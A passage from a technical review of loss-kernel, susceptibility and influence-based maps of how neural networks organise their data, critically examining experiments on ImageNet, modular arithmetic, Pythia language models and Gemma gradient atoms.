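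UMAP can also distort the similarities it does show. According to *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), the relative positions of its clusters are largely arbitrary, and their separation depends strongly on the settings. *DRtool* (2025) warns that UMAP's output often has clusters even when the data have none, and *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites evidence from genetic data that UMAP often misrepresents neighbourhoods too. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises confirming by experiment anything that a UMAP picture suggests.

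The loss kernel also differs from attribution proper, which traces a network's behaviour back to its training examples. The kernel is symmetric and covers any inputs, including inputs outside the training data. The photographs in the ImageNet map come from a validation set, so none of them influenced the network. Their entries can still be read hypothetically, as the influence a photograph would have if it were added to the training data with a small weight. Adam and colleagues stress that the kernel shows correlation, not causation, and recommend using it to find hypotheses to test.

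### Addition and division modulo 97

Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after division by 97, so 50 + 60 is 13. Division reverses multiplication. For example, 1 ÷ 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. Adam and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition and division until it got every training example right. If the network used separate weights for the two operations, every covariance between an addition and a division would be zero.

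The kernel was computed for 10,000 inputs, half from each operation, using 30 random walks of 800 recorded steps. The UMAP plot had one cluster for addition and another for division, plus a small third cluster for divisions of zero, where the answer is always zero. The same separation appears in the kernel matrix, where covariances between the two operations lay in a narrow band around zero, while those within an operation were much larger and had a long tail.

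A single direction also separated most of the inputs. Adam and colleagues looked at how far each input's loss rose above its trained value and found the axis along which these changes varied most. This axis separated addition from division with a ROC-AUC of 0.931, meaning a randomly chosen addition and a randomly chosen division fall in the right order along it 93.1% of the time.

The test is easier than it looks, because Adam and colleagues gave each operation its own symbols for the numbers to encourage separate mechanisms. A transformer has a separate list of weights for every symbol, so part of the network was split between the tasks before training began. Random changes to one task's symbol weights would affect that task and barely affect the other, even if both tasks used all the remaining weights. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the network's mechanisms well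 enough to say whether those mechanisms are really separate.

A harder test would use the same number symbols for both operations and change only the operation symbol. Another would confine the random walk to weights that both tasks use. Kreer and colleagues already do something similar in language models, varying only the attention weights.

### Ten thousand photographs

Inception-v1 is an image classifier from 2014 that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. The class names come from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree, with fox terriers under dogs and dogs under mammals. Training doesn't use this tree and treats the labels as 1,000 unrelated options. Any match between the network's loss kernel and the tree must therefore come from the photographs and how the network processes them.

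Adam and colleagues computed the kernel for 10,000 photographs from 15 walks of 500 recorded steps, which took three hours on four A100 processors. They therefore estimated the correlation for each of about 50 million pairs of photographs from 7,500 settings of the weights. The correlation for an unrelated pair would have a standard error of about 0.012 even if the settings were all independent, which successive steps of a walk are not. Weak correlations can therefore be noise, and they found that the quality of the results depended a lot on the number of recorded steps.

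The strongest loss correlations were easy to interpret because the photographs often shared a texture, shape, colour or kind of scene, such as fluffy fur, circular objects or cluttered rooms. In the UMAP plot, animals lay on one side and objects on the other, with fruit and vegetables in between. Dogs, primates, birds, insects, musical instruments and vehicles each had their own region.

UMAP can get details like the position of the fruit and vegetables wrong, so the matrix is better evidence. When Adam and colleagues sorted its rows and columns by WordNet position, it had blocks of high correlation similar to those in a table of distances within the WordNet tree.

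They also measured the match with a number they call taxonomic lift. For each photograph they took the 30 others with the highest correlations, leaving out those with the same label. They then counted how often such a neighbour shared an ancestor with the photograph at a given depth of the tree:

$$\text{Lift}(d, d') = \frac{P(\text{neighbour shares an ancestor at depth } d' \mid \text{label at depth } d)}{P(\text{random pair shares an ancestor at depth } d')}$$

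If 40% of neighbours share an ancestor at a given depth and 10% of random pairs do, the lift is 4. Lift was above 1, increased with the depth of the photograph's label, and peaked at intermediate ancestors. Lift has to be close to 1 near the root because almost every pair shares an ancestor there.

The formula, as Adam and colleagues write it, is flawed because the numerator covers only photographs whose labels are at depth $d$, while the denominator covers all pairs. Suppose a tenth of the photographs show dogs, and no other labels share an ancestor as deep in the tree as "dog". A random pair then shares an ancestor at that depth 1% of the time, but a random partner for a dog is another dog 10% of the time, so randomly chosen neighbours would have a lift of 10. This could explain part of the increase in lift with depth. Dividing by the rate for random partners of the same photographs would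 fix the flaw.

### Labels from an untrained network

A more serious problem is that the loss depends on the label, so the labels can affect the kernel before the network has learned anything. Adam and colleagues recovered the labels perfectly after only 10 sampling steps on an untrained network. They attribute this to random changes in the weights of the output layer. A change that raises the score for "goldfish" lowers the loss on every photograph labelled as a goldfish, whatever the photograph shows.

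A result from Hanawa and colleagues shows how strong this effect is. For a linear classifier, they split the cosine between two examples' gradients (their dot product divided by both lengths) into two factors:

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \cos(r_i, r_j)\,\cos(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input and $r_i$ is the residual, which is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct label. An untrained network with 1,000 classes assigns each class a probability of about 0.001. Two photographs with the same label therefore have identical residuals, with a cosine of 1. If the labels differ, the cosine is $-1/999$, or about −0.001. The first factor thus sorts the photographs by label even before training.

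To deal with this, Adam and colleagues deleted the links between photographs with the same label before UMAP drew the ImageNet map. Two photographs of the same terrier breed can still appear close together, but only because they share neighbours. Deleting the links removes the most obvious label leak. The match with WordNet doesn't depend on those links, since lift also ignores pairs with the same label.

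Some of the match could still come from the output layer. Suppose a network gives an image of a terrier and an image of a spaniel each a probability of 0.6 for the right breed and 0.4 for "collie". The two images' residuals have a cosine of 0.5 because they share a mistake. This similarity is information about the network, but the predicted probabilities already show it without a random walk.

### How the map forms during training

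Adam and colleagues also drew the map at several points in training, using the same UMAP settings and deleting links in the same way. At the start, the map had no coherent structure apart from a few outliers. By step 710 animals had begun to separate from objects, and by step 1388 the dogs formed a cluster. Many smaller groups had separated by step 3290, and the map had reached its final form by step 5298.

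Saxe and colleagues derived the same order, broad distinctions before fine ones, for a linear network learning a family tree. This makes it plausible that real image networks learn in that order too. But the evidence is a series of UMAP pictures, and a network with fixed features can also learn broad distinctions first.

The two-factor formula suggests that the empty map at the start doesn't prove training created the structure. In an untrained network, the residual factor is about −0.001 for every pair with different labels, so it hides any similarity between their features. The untrained network might already have represented dogs similarly because they look alike, and the loss kernel would barely have shown it. Similarities between activations would be a better check because they don't depend on labels.

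### Why so few photographs oppose each other

Kreer and colleagues examined the same kind of correlation in Inception-v1 and found very little strong opposition. For a photograph of a lemon, the most helpful training images included oranges and apples. The most harmful images typically had scores only about a tenth as large as the most helpful ones. They suggest that the network learns early to raise the probability of every fruit when shown any fruit, which would make training images of different fruits helpful to one another.

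These scores often identified the same images as most helpful as did scores from EK-FAC, a standard way of approximating the inverse Hessian. But EK-FAC's harmful scores were often about as large as its helpful ones, and sometimes one method scored an image as helpful while the other scored it as harmful.

A thousand equally correlated classes can't have a pairwise correlation below about −0.001, which may partly explain the lack of opposition in the loss kernel. General damage may also contribute, because a random change that makes the network worse overall raises most losses at once and so adds a positive term to most covariances. The classical formula has no such term and uses the two examples' own losses only through their slopes, so a pair with a harmful classical score could have a correlation near zero, or even a positive one. The lack of opposition is therefore weak evidence that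 the photographs don't compete in training.

### The size of the random changes

The loss kernel also depends on how far the weights can move from their trained values. The setting $\gamma$ controls the strength of the pull back towards those values. In a direction where the loss is flat, a weight varies with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, which is 0.1 for $\gamma = 100$, about 0.028 for $\gamma = 1{,}300$, and about 0.016 for $\gamma = 4{,}000$, the value used for the main ImageNet map.

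Adam and colleagues grouped the photographs by average colour and calculated a lift for colour in the same way as for WordNet. With a weak pull, neighbours tended to share a colour, and blue photographs had notably low correlations with orange ones. As the pull became stronger, the lift for colour fell and the lift for WordNet categories rose sharply. (The flaw in the lift formula doesn't affect this comparison, because the bottom line stays the same.)

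Both maps correctly describe how the same network responds to random changes. But a researcher who picks $\gamma$ because the map looks like WordNet can't use the resemblance as evidence that the network is organised like WordNet. The choice of $\gamma$ needs another justification, such as how well the scores predict the results of retraining.

Adam and colleagues point out that the kernel stops changing much once $\gamma$ is somewhere between 900 and 1,500. They measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a comparison of two similarity matrices that gives 1 if they have the same pattern. The stability is reassuring, but it may have a simple cause. To leading order, the covariance is a damped influence score:

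$$K_{ij} \approx g_i^{\top}\,(n\beta \bar{H} + \gamma I)^{-1} g_j$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the Hessian of the average training loss and $n\beta$ is the weight of that loss in the random walk. When $\gamma$ is large enough, the inverse is almost the identity matrix divided by $\gamma$. Turning the covariance into a correlation then cancels $\gamma$, and what remains is the cosine between the two gradients.

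The main map used $n\beta = 20$. At this value, the training loss restrains the weights more than the pull does only in directions where the average loss has a curvature above 200. There may be few such directions. If so, a map made from plain gradient cosines, which needs no random walks, might look much the same.

Kreer and colleagues provide mixed evidence on whether the sampling is worthwhile. With CIFAR-10 photographs, their covariances predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC and better than plain products of gradients. With a small language model, the gradient products did better, scoring 0.198 against 0.110 for the covariances. The CIFAR-10 results varied substantially between random seeds, and Kreer and colleagues considered the possibility that influence functions in general don't capture the real effect of individual examples.

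### A thousand wrong labels

In another experiment, Adam and colleagues gave 1,000 random ImageNet training images the wrong labels and trained Inception-v1 until it converged. A mislabelled image shares features with images that have a different label, so the network has to memorise it. The researchers expected memorised images to need very precise weights, which would make the losses on those images vary more when the weights change.

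The losses on mislabelled images had a mean variance of 2.138, compared with 1.112 for the others. Variance alone identified most of the mislabelled images, with a ROC-AUC of 0.958. These images also formed their own cluster on the map.

This is the most convincing of the ImageNet results, because Adam and colleagues changed the training data and knew which images should stand out. It also shows that a cluster need not correspond to a feature. The mislabeled images were chosen at random, so they had no subject in common. They probably cluster because the network easily forgets wrong labels, and changes that make it forget one tend to make it forget others. The images could also be detected without the map, from the variances on the diagonal of the matrix.

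### Comparison with activations

A dataset can also be mapped by running each input through the network once and comparing the activations, which takes much less computation than the loss kernel. Adam and colleagues call the relation between activation similarity and the loss kernel a key open question. An activation map might match WordNet just as well, in which case the match would be no reason to prefer the loss kernel.

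The experiments by Hanawa and colleagues are a useful guide because the loss kernel approaches gradient cosines when the pull is strong. They trained classifiers on six image, text and tabular datasets, and checked whether the training example most similar to a test example belonged to the same class. In a harder test, they randomly merged the original classes into two new ones, trained a network to tell only the new classes apart, and checked whether the most similar training example came from the same original class. The table gives the average success rates.

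| Cosine similarity of | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| All hidden layers | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Loss gradients | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Gradients were nearly perfect in the first test, but they had the advantage of containing the labels. In the second test, where the labels couldn't help, residuals alone did no better than chance. Gradients only slightly outperformed the activations of all hidden layers, by much less than the spread between experiments. On two datasets, however, the activations' rankings stayed similar when Hanawa and colleagues replaced the trained network with an untrained one, so those rankings partly reflected the inputs and the architecture.

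Two methods can have similar success rates but find different structure. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared the methods' similarity matrices directly in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They fine-tuned seven language models on each of five datasets and compared the matrices using CKA, nearest-neighbour overlap and rank correlation. Different gradient methods produced similar matrices, but these agreed poorly with matrices from activations. So a map based on losses could well differ from one based on activations.

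They also found that gradients with and without the inverse Hessian gave similar matrices but almost uncorrelated rankings of the training examples. A method that recovers the overall pattern well may therefore still misidentify which examples matter most for a particular output.

The same comparison on the 10,000 ImageNet photographs would take fairly little compute, because the kernel already exists and the activations need only one pass. It should leave out pairs with the same label and include gradient cosines and an untrained network. If the loss kernel and the activations disagreed, the informative pairs of photographs would be those that are close on one map and far apart on the other. A researcher could train the network a little more on one photograph of each pair and measure the change in the loss on the other. The loss kernel would add information beyond the activations if it predicted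 those changes better than they did.

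## Maps of language models

Early research on influence in large language models ranked training passages by how much they raised the probability of a single answer from the model. These rankings don't show how the model organises its training data as a whole. Later methods tried to map this organisation directly.

### A long tail of small influences

Grosse and colleagues produced such lists in 2023 for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They scored millions of training passages by how much one extra copy of each would raise the log-probability of a chosen answer. For most answers, the top 500 scores out of 5 million followed a power law. One fitted exponent was 2.1, so scores twice as high were slightly less than half as common. Under this fit, passages in a lower range of scores, such as 1 to 2, have slightly more total influence than those in the range twice as high, 2 to 4.

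In the eight plotted examples, influence scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1, the level at which one extra copy of a training document would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of this research, describes the influence as following a power law but being "still diffuse".

The top passages have a disproportionate influence, but much of the total comes from the rest. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of all helpful influence, depending on the answer. In a scan of 10 million passages, that 1% is 100,000 passages, far more than anyone would read. A list of the top 50 shows only the extreme end of the distribution and doesn't show whether two answers depend on the same passages.

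The 12% to 52% range leaves out harmful influence. Grosse and colleagues suspect that this omission makes influence look more spread out than it is. If many passages raise or lower an answer's probability more or less at random, their effects largely cancel when summed over examples, but counting only the increases leaves nothing to offset them.

### One vector per token

Language models read and predict text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes each token by how the parts of a network respond to it. The paper measures this with susceptibility, which is how one component responds when some data is given slightly more weight. The component is usually an attention head, one of the units that carry information between positions in a transformer.

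For a token $y$ that follows a text $x$, the susceptibility of component $C$ is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\big(\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big)$$

Here $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the token, $L$ is the average loss over all the data, and $\phi_C$ is the rise in $L$ when only the weights of $C$ change. The covariance is taken over the same kind of cloud of weights as in the Bayesian influence function. In a model with 16 heads, each token has 16 susceptibilities, so it is a point in a 16-dimensional space, and a few hundred thousand tokens form a point cloud.

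A negative susceptibility means that changes to the head that hurt the model overall tend to hurt this token's prediction even more. This is usually called expression, because the head seems to help predict the token. A positive susceptibility is called suppression, as if the head hindered the prediction.

"Suppressed" is too strong a name for tokens with positive susceptibility. Because the formula subtracts the average loss, a token can have a positive susceptibility even if it doesn't depend on the head. Suppose that damaging a head raises the average loss by 1, the loss on one token by 3 and the loss on another by 0. Relative to the average, the two tokens' losses change by +2 and −1, so the second token counts as suppressed even though the head has no effect on it. The subtraction also makes each component's susceptibilities average to zero over the data, so every map of them contains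 both signs.

Susceptibilities also reveal little about whether two examples oppose each other, because the formula compares each example with the overall loss, not with other examples. For example, the single-weight classifier of blue skies could have 50 planes and 50 other images. If it predicts a plane with probability 0.5, each plane has an influence score of −0.01 on each non-plane image. But moving the weight up or down by the same amount raises the overall loss equally, and the loss on planes when the weight moves up equals the loss on the other images when it moves down. The losses on both groups therefore covary equally with the overall loss, so every susceptibility is zero.

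The gradient of the overall loss is zero at a minimum, so the product of gradients that usually dominates an influence score is absent from a susceptibility. Two tokens can therefore depend on the same heads and lie close together on the map even if their gradients push the weights in opposite directions.

### How the map of a small transformer develops

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) mapped a transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. They computed susceptibilities for 260,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text, including computer code, patents and emails, and used UMAP to plot each token as a point. They coloured the points according to which of eight predefined patterns the token fit, such as numbers, brackets or the starts of words.

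At the end of training, one direction accounted for 95% of the variance. A token's position along this direction reflects its average susceptibility across all heads, so the main contrast is between expression and suppression. Wang and colleagues suggest that this contrast may be fundamental to how neural networks compute, and compare it with excitation and inhibition in the brain.

A simpler explanation is that some predictions are more fragile than others, whichever head changes. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this in a larger model. It replaces the usual cloud with random noise around the trained weights, chosen without regard to the loss. The leading direction then explains 87% of the variance, compared with 71% for the usual cloud. A single dominant axis is therefore weak evidence of a division of labour within the network.

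The second direction explains less than 3% of the variance but is easier to connect with a mechanism. It separates word endings from induction tokens, which complete a pair of tokens that has already appeared. If "the cat" occurs twice, the second "cat" is an induction token. Induction heads predict such tokens by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. They rely on heads in the first layer that record which token came before. Earlier research had identified these heads in the same model by other means, and they contributed strongly to the second direction.

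At training step 900 of 50,000, the colours were mostly mixed. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when earlier research indicates that the induction heads form, the second direction's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. This measurement doesn't use UMAP, so it is better evidence than the pictures that the map changed with the network's internal mechanism.

The map also revealed an unexpected "spacing fin" of blank-space tokens that follow other blank spaces, roughly ordered by how many spaces came before. The average susceptibilities of several heads also changed with that number, which suggests that the network in some sense counts spaces. Wang and colleagues have no mechanism to explain this, and they note that the model's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, makes spaces unusually common. The fin is not visible in a plot of the first three principal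 components. To guard against false clusters, they redrew the UMAP plot with neighbourhoods ranging from 15 points to the equivalent of 8,000 and ignored any structure that did not appear in every plot.

They repeated the analysis on three more networks, trained from different starting weights and with the data in a different order. Different heads handled induction in each network, but the maps had similar layouts, with the same kinds of tokens in similar places and a spacing fin in each. The layouts can match because the distances between points don't depend on which head is which, just as an influence matrix stays the same when its features rotate. In the first network, the fin broke away from the main body and later rejoined it. A similar separation occurred in the second network but not in the other two.

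The agreement between the maps makes it unlikely that the layout is an accident of one training run. But all four networks had the same architecture, tokenizer and training text, so the shared layout could reflect regularities in the text that almost any reasonable model would learn. Wang and colleagues also compared the maps mostly by eye.

### Why tokens might cluster

Gordon and colleagues make this link to the text explicit by imagining a table of the probability of every possible next token after every possible context. They split the table into modes by singular value decomposition, as Saxe and colleagues did with their table of animals and plants. Each mode pairs a pattern among contexts with a pattern among next tokens.

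The smallest example has three equally common contexts that end with a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, a newline always follows the second, and either is equally likely to follow the third. The strongest mode treats all three contexts alike and predicts an even mix of the two continuations. The other mode contrasts capitalised words with newlines, so the first two contexts are at opposite positions and the ambiguous third is at zero.

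The susceptibility vector of a token can then be written as a sum over modes:

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar{\chi}$$

The number $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how well context pattern $\alpha$ and token pattern $\beta$ fit this case, and it depends only on the text. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the network's response to that pair of patterns, and $\bar{\chi}$ is the same for every token. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their $s$ values are similar, and so are their susceptibility vectors. A cluster would then form wherever many tokens share a strong mode to which the network responds strongly.

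The equation is exact, but the conclusion also assumes that the network responds weakly to the fine distinctions in the weaker modes. The modes are new axes for the space of all contexts and tokens, in which any two different cases are at right angles. Two cases can therefore be similar in the strongest modes but not across all modes, and their vectors will be close only if the weaker modes have little effect on the network. That is plausible for a small network, but decomposing the text can't establish how the network responds.

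Nobody can compute the modes of real text, because the full table of probabilities is unknown. Gordon and colleagues therefore treat the modes as an explanation of the clusters they find, without checking each cluster against a mode. The equation also holds for an untrained network, so it doesn't show by itself that training created the clusters.

### Five hundred clusters

The main experiment used Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model from a family that researchers often study because its training checkpoints are public. Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens, again from 13 kinds of text. They subtracted each token's average susceptibility across the components to remove the dominant axis of expression and suppression. They then linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours.

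They then searched for groups with low conductance, which is the share of the members' total link weight that goes to tokens outside the group. Each search takes a random walk from a random token, with occasional jumps back to it, and ranks the other tokens by how often the walk visits them. The program cuts the ranking at the point where the tokens above the cut have the lowest conductance as a group. It discards groups of fewer than 20 tokens and groups that include nearly everything the walk reached, then repeats the search on the tokens that remain.

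The search found 510 clusters. Many of them distinguish between uses of the same token. For example, an opening bracket belongs to one cluster when it follows a function name and to another when it introduces an option in a multiple-choice question. Other clusters group different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the cluster labels, and Gordon and colleagues reviewed them. They also examined 30 random clusters in more detail and found that in most of them, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens. A theme is easier to find when all the tokens in a cluster are the same, as in a cluster that contains only the exponent 2. Clusters that separate different uses of the same token, or group different tokens together, are better evidence that the network's response depends on more than the token's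 identity.

By comparison, the version with plain noise gave 288 clusters, which were smaller and contained less varied tokens. It also did not separate opening from closing quotation marks. The shape of the loss around the trained weights therefore seems to add information that plain noise alone does not provide.

Gordon and colleagues also compared their clusters with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are the features, and a feature often responds to a recognisable pattern in text. No suitable autoencoders existed for Pythia-14M, so the comparison used three layers of Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features per layer.

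A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80% of a sample of up to 30 of the cluster's tokens. "Unusually active" meant roughly within the top 10% of the feature's activations in the surrounding text. By this standard, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a matching feature.

There is no reported chance rate for a match, so it's hard to tell how impressive 50.8% is. The nearest figure is that the matched features were usually active on less than 5% of the tokens in other, randomly chosen clusters, so a random collection of tokens would almost never reach 80%. But this comparison is too easy, because many clusters consist mostly of one token, and among nearly 100,000 features there may well be one that responds to that token. A harder test would be to build groups with the same mix of final tokens as the real clusters, ignoring the susceptibilities, and count how many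 had a match. Without that test, the match rate shows that the two methods often pick up similar patterns, but not how much of the similarity comes from the tokens themselves.

### Do the clusters survive in larger models?

Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities of the same tokens in five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters from Pythia-14M had conductance well below 1 in all of them, compared with about 1 for random groups of tokens. The clusters came from one model and the links from another, so the low conductance isn't just a result of searching for it. But the random groups are again a weak baseline, because two occurrences of the same token may be close together in almost any model.

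Searches for new clusters in the larger models found between 241 and 358, fewer than in the smallest one. Most of them repeated patterns already found in Pythia-14M. If larger models respond to more patterns, they should have more clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest several reasons for the decline, including the difficulty of sampling so many weights. Runs on the largest model also took up to five days on 40 Nvidia H200 processors.

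Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that sampling may be a serious problem at this size. In Pythia-1B, the usual settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the loss had almost no effect and only random noise remained. This is close to the noise baseline that gave worse clusters in Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues used the same strength of pull for every model, so the maps of their largest models may partly describe networks that no longer behave like the trained ones.

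Ji and colleagues also tested whether the local shape of the loss matches what components do. They identified the components that Pythia-1B uses to match brackets by removing or changing component outputs. They then measured how tightly the loss constrained each component at 154 points in training, staying close enough to the trained weights to preserve the model's predictions. Changes in this measure had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing the component. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it is weak evidence that an individual head's role can be inferred from the loss around it. Researchers have applied susceptibilities and related methods to models with up to 9 billion parameters.

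### Influence between kinds of token

Susceptibilities compare tokens with parts of a network, whereas Lee and colleagues compared tokens with one another in the language-model experiments of *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They applied the Bayesian influence function, scaled to a correlation between −1 and 1, to Pythia-14M on 600 passages of 55 tokens each. Recording the loss on every token separately takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes these losses anyway.

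This gives 33,000 tokens and more than 500 million pairs. To make sense of these pairs, Lee and colleagues sorted the tokens into six classes: parts of words, word endings, formatting, induction tokens, left delimiters such as "(" and right delimiters such as ")". For each pair of classes, they averaged the influence over all token pairs, leaving out pairs of identical tokens. As before, positive scores mean helpful influence.

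The average influence of induction tokens on one another began to increase at about step 128, grew until about step 30,000, and then declined. An earlier study of the Pythia models found that the induction mechanism forms and weakens on a similar schedule.

The public checkpoints are too far apart to show the early changes in detail, so Lee and colleagues trained a new copy of Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps. They measured influence on sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first, with no tokens shared between sequences. Influence between the second halves of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and levelled off, while influence involving the first halves hardly changed. The rise came just after the attention heads that become induction heads began to copy repeated sequences.

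This is the clearest evidence in these maps that influence can reflect something a language model has learned. The sequences have only repetition in common, much as the objects in the family-tree network had nothing in common in their inputs. A mechanism for copying repeated text explains why the sequences' losses rise and fall together, but similarity between their tokens can't.

By contrast, left and right delimiters had a helpful influence on each other very early in training, but the average influence soon became harmful. This resembles the change between dog and sparrow. At first the model may only need to learn that both delimiters are punctuation, and later it has to predict an opening bracket in some places and a closing one in others. Lee and colleagues interpret the change as the model learning to distinguish the two classes. But in the family-tree network the harm peaked before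 the network separated its classes, so the sign of the influence alone doesn't show how far a model has progressed in learning the distinction.

The average also hides differences within the classes. When Lee and colleagues separated the types of bracket, they found that left and right brackets of the same type could come to help each other as training went on, except for parentheses. The types that showed this were curly, square and angle brackets. Suppose that all four types were equally common, and that left and right brackets had a correlation of +0.1 when they were of the same type and −0.1 otherwise. The class average would be −0.05, and a reader would conclude from it that left and right delimiters oppose each other. This cancellation occurs in a sum over pairs of examples, and a finer set of classes reveals it.

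Lee and colleagues also tested whether influence could predict a token's class. For each token, they took the 30 other tokens with the most helpful influence and predicted the class most over-represented among them. By the end of training, the share of each class's tokens identified correctly (recall) was higher than that class's share of all tokens, which they treat as better than chance.

That baseline is too low for rare classes. If a class makes up 1% of the tokens, 30 randomly chosen neighbours include at least one member about 26% of the time. The method divides each count by the class's frequency, so one neighbour from a rare class can outweigh many from a common one. Random neighbours could therefore give a recall of around 25%, well above the supposed 1%. The overall increase in recall during training is more convincing, because the class frequencies stayed the same. Shuffling the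 class labels would give a proper chance level.

### Splitting gradients into shared parts

The researchers in that study chose the classes, so the averages could only reveal patterns that fitted those classes. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) looks for patterns without choosing categories first. The model was Google's Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned on 5,000 instruction-response pairs. Fine-tuning changed only a small set of 2.2 million added weights.

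Rosser computed the gradient of the loss on each of the 5,000 documents, compressed it to 6,800 numbers and divided each number by the square root of the approximate curvature in its direction. Dot products between the resulting vectors approximate influence scores, up to a constant factor. After scaling each vector to length 1, Rosser split it into a sparse combination of 500 shared directions, or atoms:

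$$\hat{g}_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{500} \alpha_{ij}\, d_j$$

Here $\hat{g}_i$ is the vector for document $i$, $d_j$ is an atom, and most of the coefficients $\alpha_{ij}$ are zero. This sparsity is the extra assumption needed to choose particular directions, because an influence matrix alone determines them only up to a rotation.

The number of documents per atom depends heavily on the penalty that enforces sparsity. At the chosen setting, a typical atom involved about 100 documents. A penalty ten times smaller gave about 2,500, and one ten times larger set every coefficient to zero.

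Rosser measured each atom's coherence by averaging the cosines between the original gradients of the 20 documents most strongly associated with it. Only five atoms scored above 0.5. They corresponded to short factual questions, grammar correction, yes-or-no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting items into several categories. Another 38 scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and the remaining 457 scored lower. Rosser considers most of the atoms noise or overly broad mixtures.

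The recognisable atoms grouped documents by type of task, such as arithmetic or grammar correction, rather than by subject, such as history or science. Two atoms covered responses that ask the user for missing input, which Rosser calls refusal. The pattern suggests that fine-tuning mainly taught the model ways of responding. It also reflects the training data, in which many documents of the same task type have responses very similar in form.

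Rosser then added the atoms to the model's weights to test whether they affect its behaviour. Each of five atoms had its own set of 100 questions, about 60 of which invited the behaviour. A simple text search detected the behaviour in the answers. The table gives the highest and lowest rates of the behaviour across five strengths and both directions.

| Behaviour | Unchanged model | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
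|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 58% | 59% | 8% |

Only bulleted lists clearly succeeded in both directions. The increases for missing input and numbered lists are too small to mean much, because a rate near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 percentage points and these are the best results from ten attempts. Rosser attributes the failure with numbered lists to a ceiling. The unchanged model's rate was already near 60%, the share of questions that invited the behaviour, but the rate for bulleted lists rose well above that share.

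Changing the weights could almost eliminate four of the behaviours, but this is weaker evidence that the atoms are specific. Large changes to the weights can damage a model, and a damaged model may stop giving yes-or-no answers or writing lists. At high strengths, the yes-or-no atom did make the model incoherent. The experiment compared each altered model with the unchanged one, but a better control would have been a model whose weights were changed by the same amount in a random direction.

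An atom's coherence, meaning how tightly its documents' gradients group together, was also a poor predictor of its effect on behaviour. The atom for bulleted lists scored only 0.103, just above the level at which Rosser starts to treat atoms as meaningful. The yes-or-no atom scored 0.647 but had a much smaller positive effect than the bulleted-list atom.

### What the groups mean

The methods produce groups that look alike, such as brackets, code and question formats, but they change and measure different things.

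| Method | What changes | What it measures | How researchers judged the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of influential passages | The weight of one training passage, by formula | Log-probability of an answer | Reading the top passages |
| Susceptibilities | Weights, at random near the trained ones | How a token's loss varies with the overall loss, head by head | Known heads, predefined patterns, labels and autoencoder features |
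| Per-token influence | Weights, at random near the trained ones | How the losses on two tokens vary together | Predefined classes and nearest neighbours |
| Gradient Atoms | Nothing when finding the atoms, then weights along each atom | Directions shared by documents' gradients | Similarity of gradients and changes in behaviour |

These differences matter most for measuring opposition between examples. Of the three methods that map many examples at once, only per-token influence measures it directly. In Gradient Atoms, an atom's sign is arbitrary, and the coherence score measures agreement within a group, not conflict between groups.

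Both Gordon and colleagues and Lee and colleagues used Pythia-14M, which offers a way to connect their maps. In the cluster study, the "<" that opens a web-page tag and the "</" that begins a closing tag fall in different clusters. If per-token influence between those clusters were harmful, the separation would coincide with a conflict in training. Helpful influence would mean that the two kinds of token benefit from each other's training data even though they rely on different combinations of heads.

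## Opposing examples observed during training

Another way to find opposing examples is to record the loss on every training example while a network trains. If the same steps repeatedly lower the loss on one group and raise it on another, fitting the two groups probably requires changing the same weights in different ways.

### Images that take turns

In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent. Each step followed the gradient of the whole training set, so random batches could not cause the changes they saw. At a given step, they picked out the training images whose loss had just risen most and those whose loss had just fallen most. The selected images were largely the same from one step to the next.

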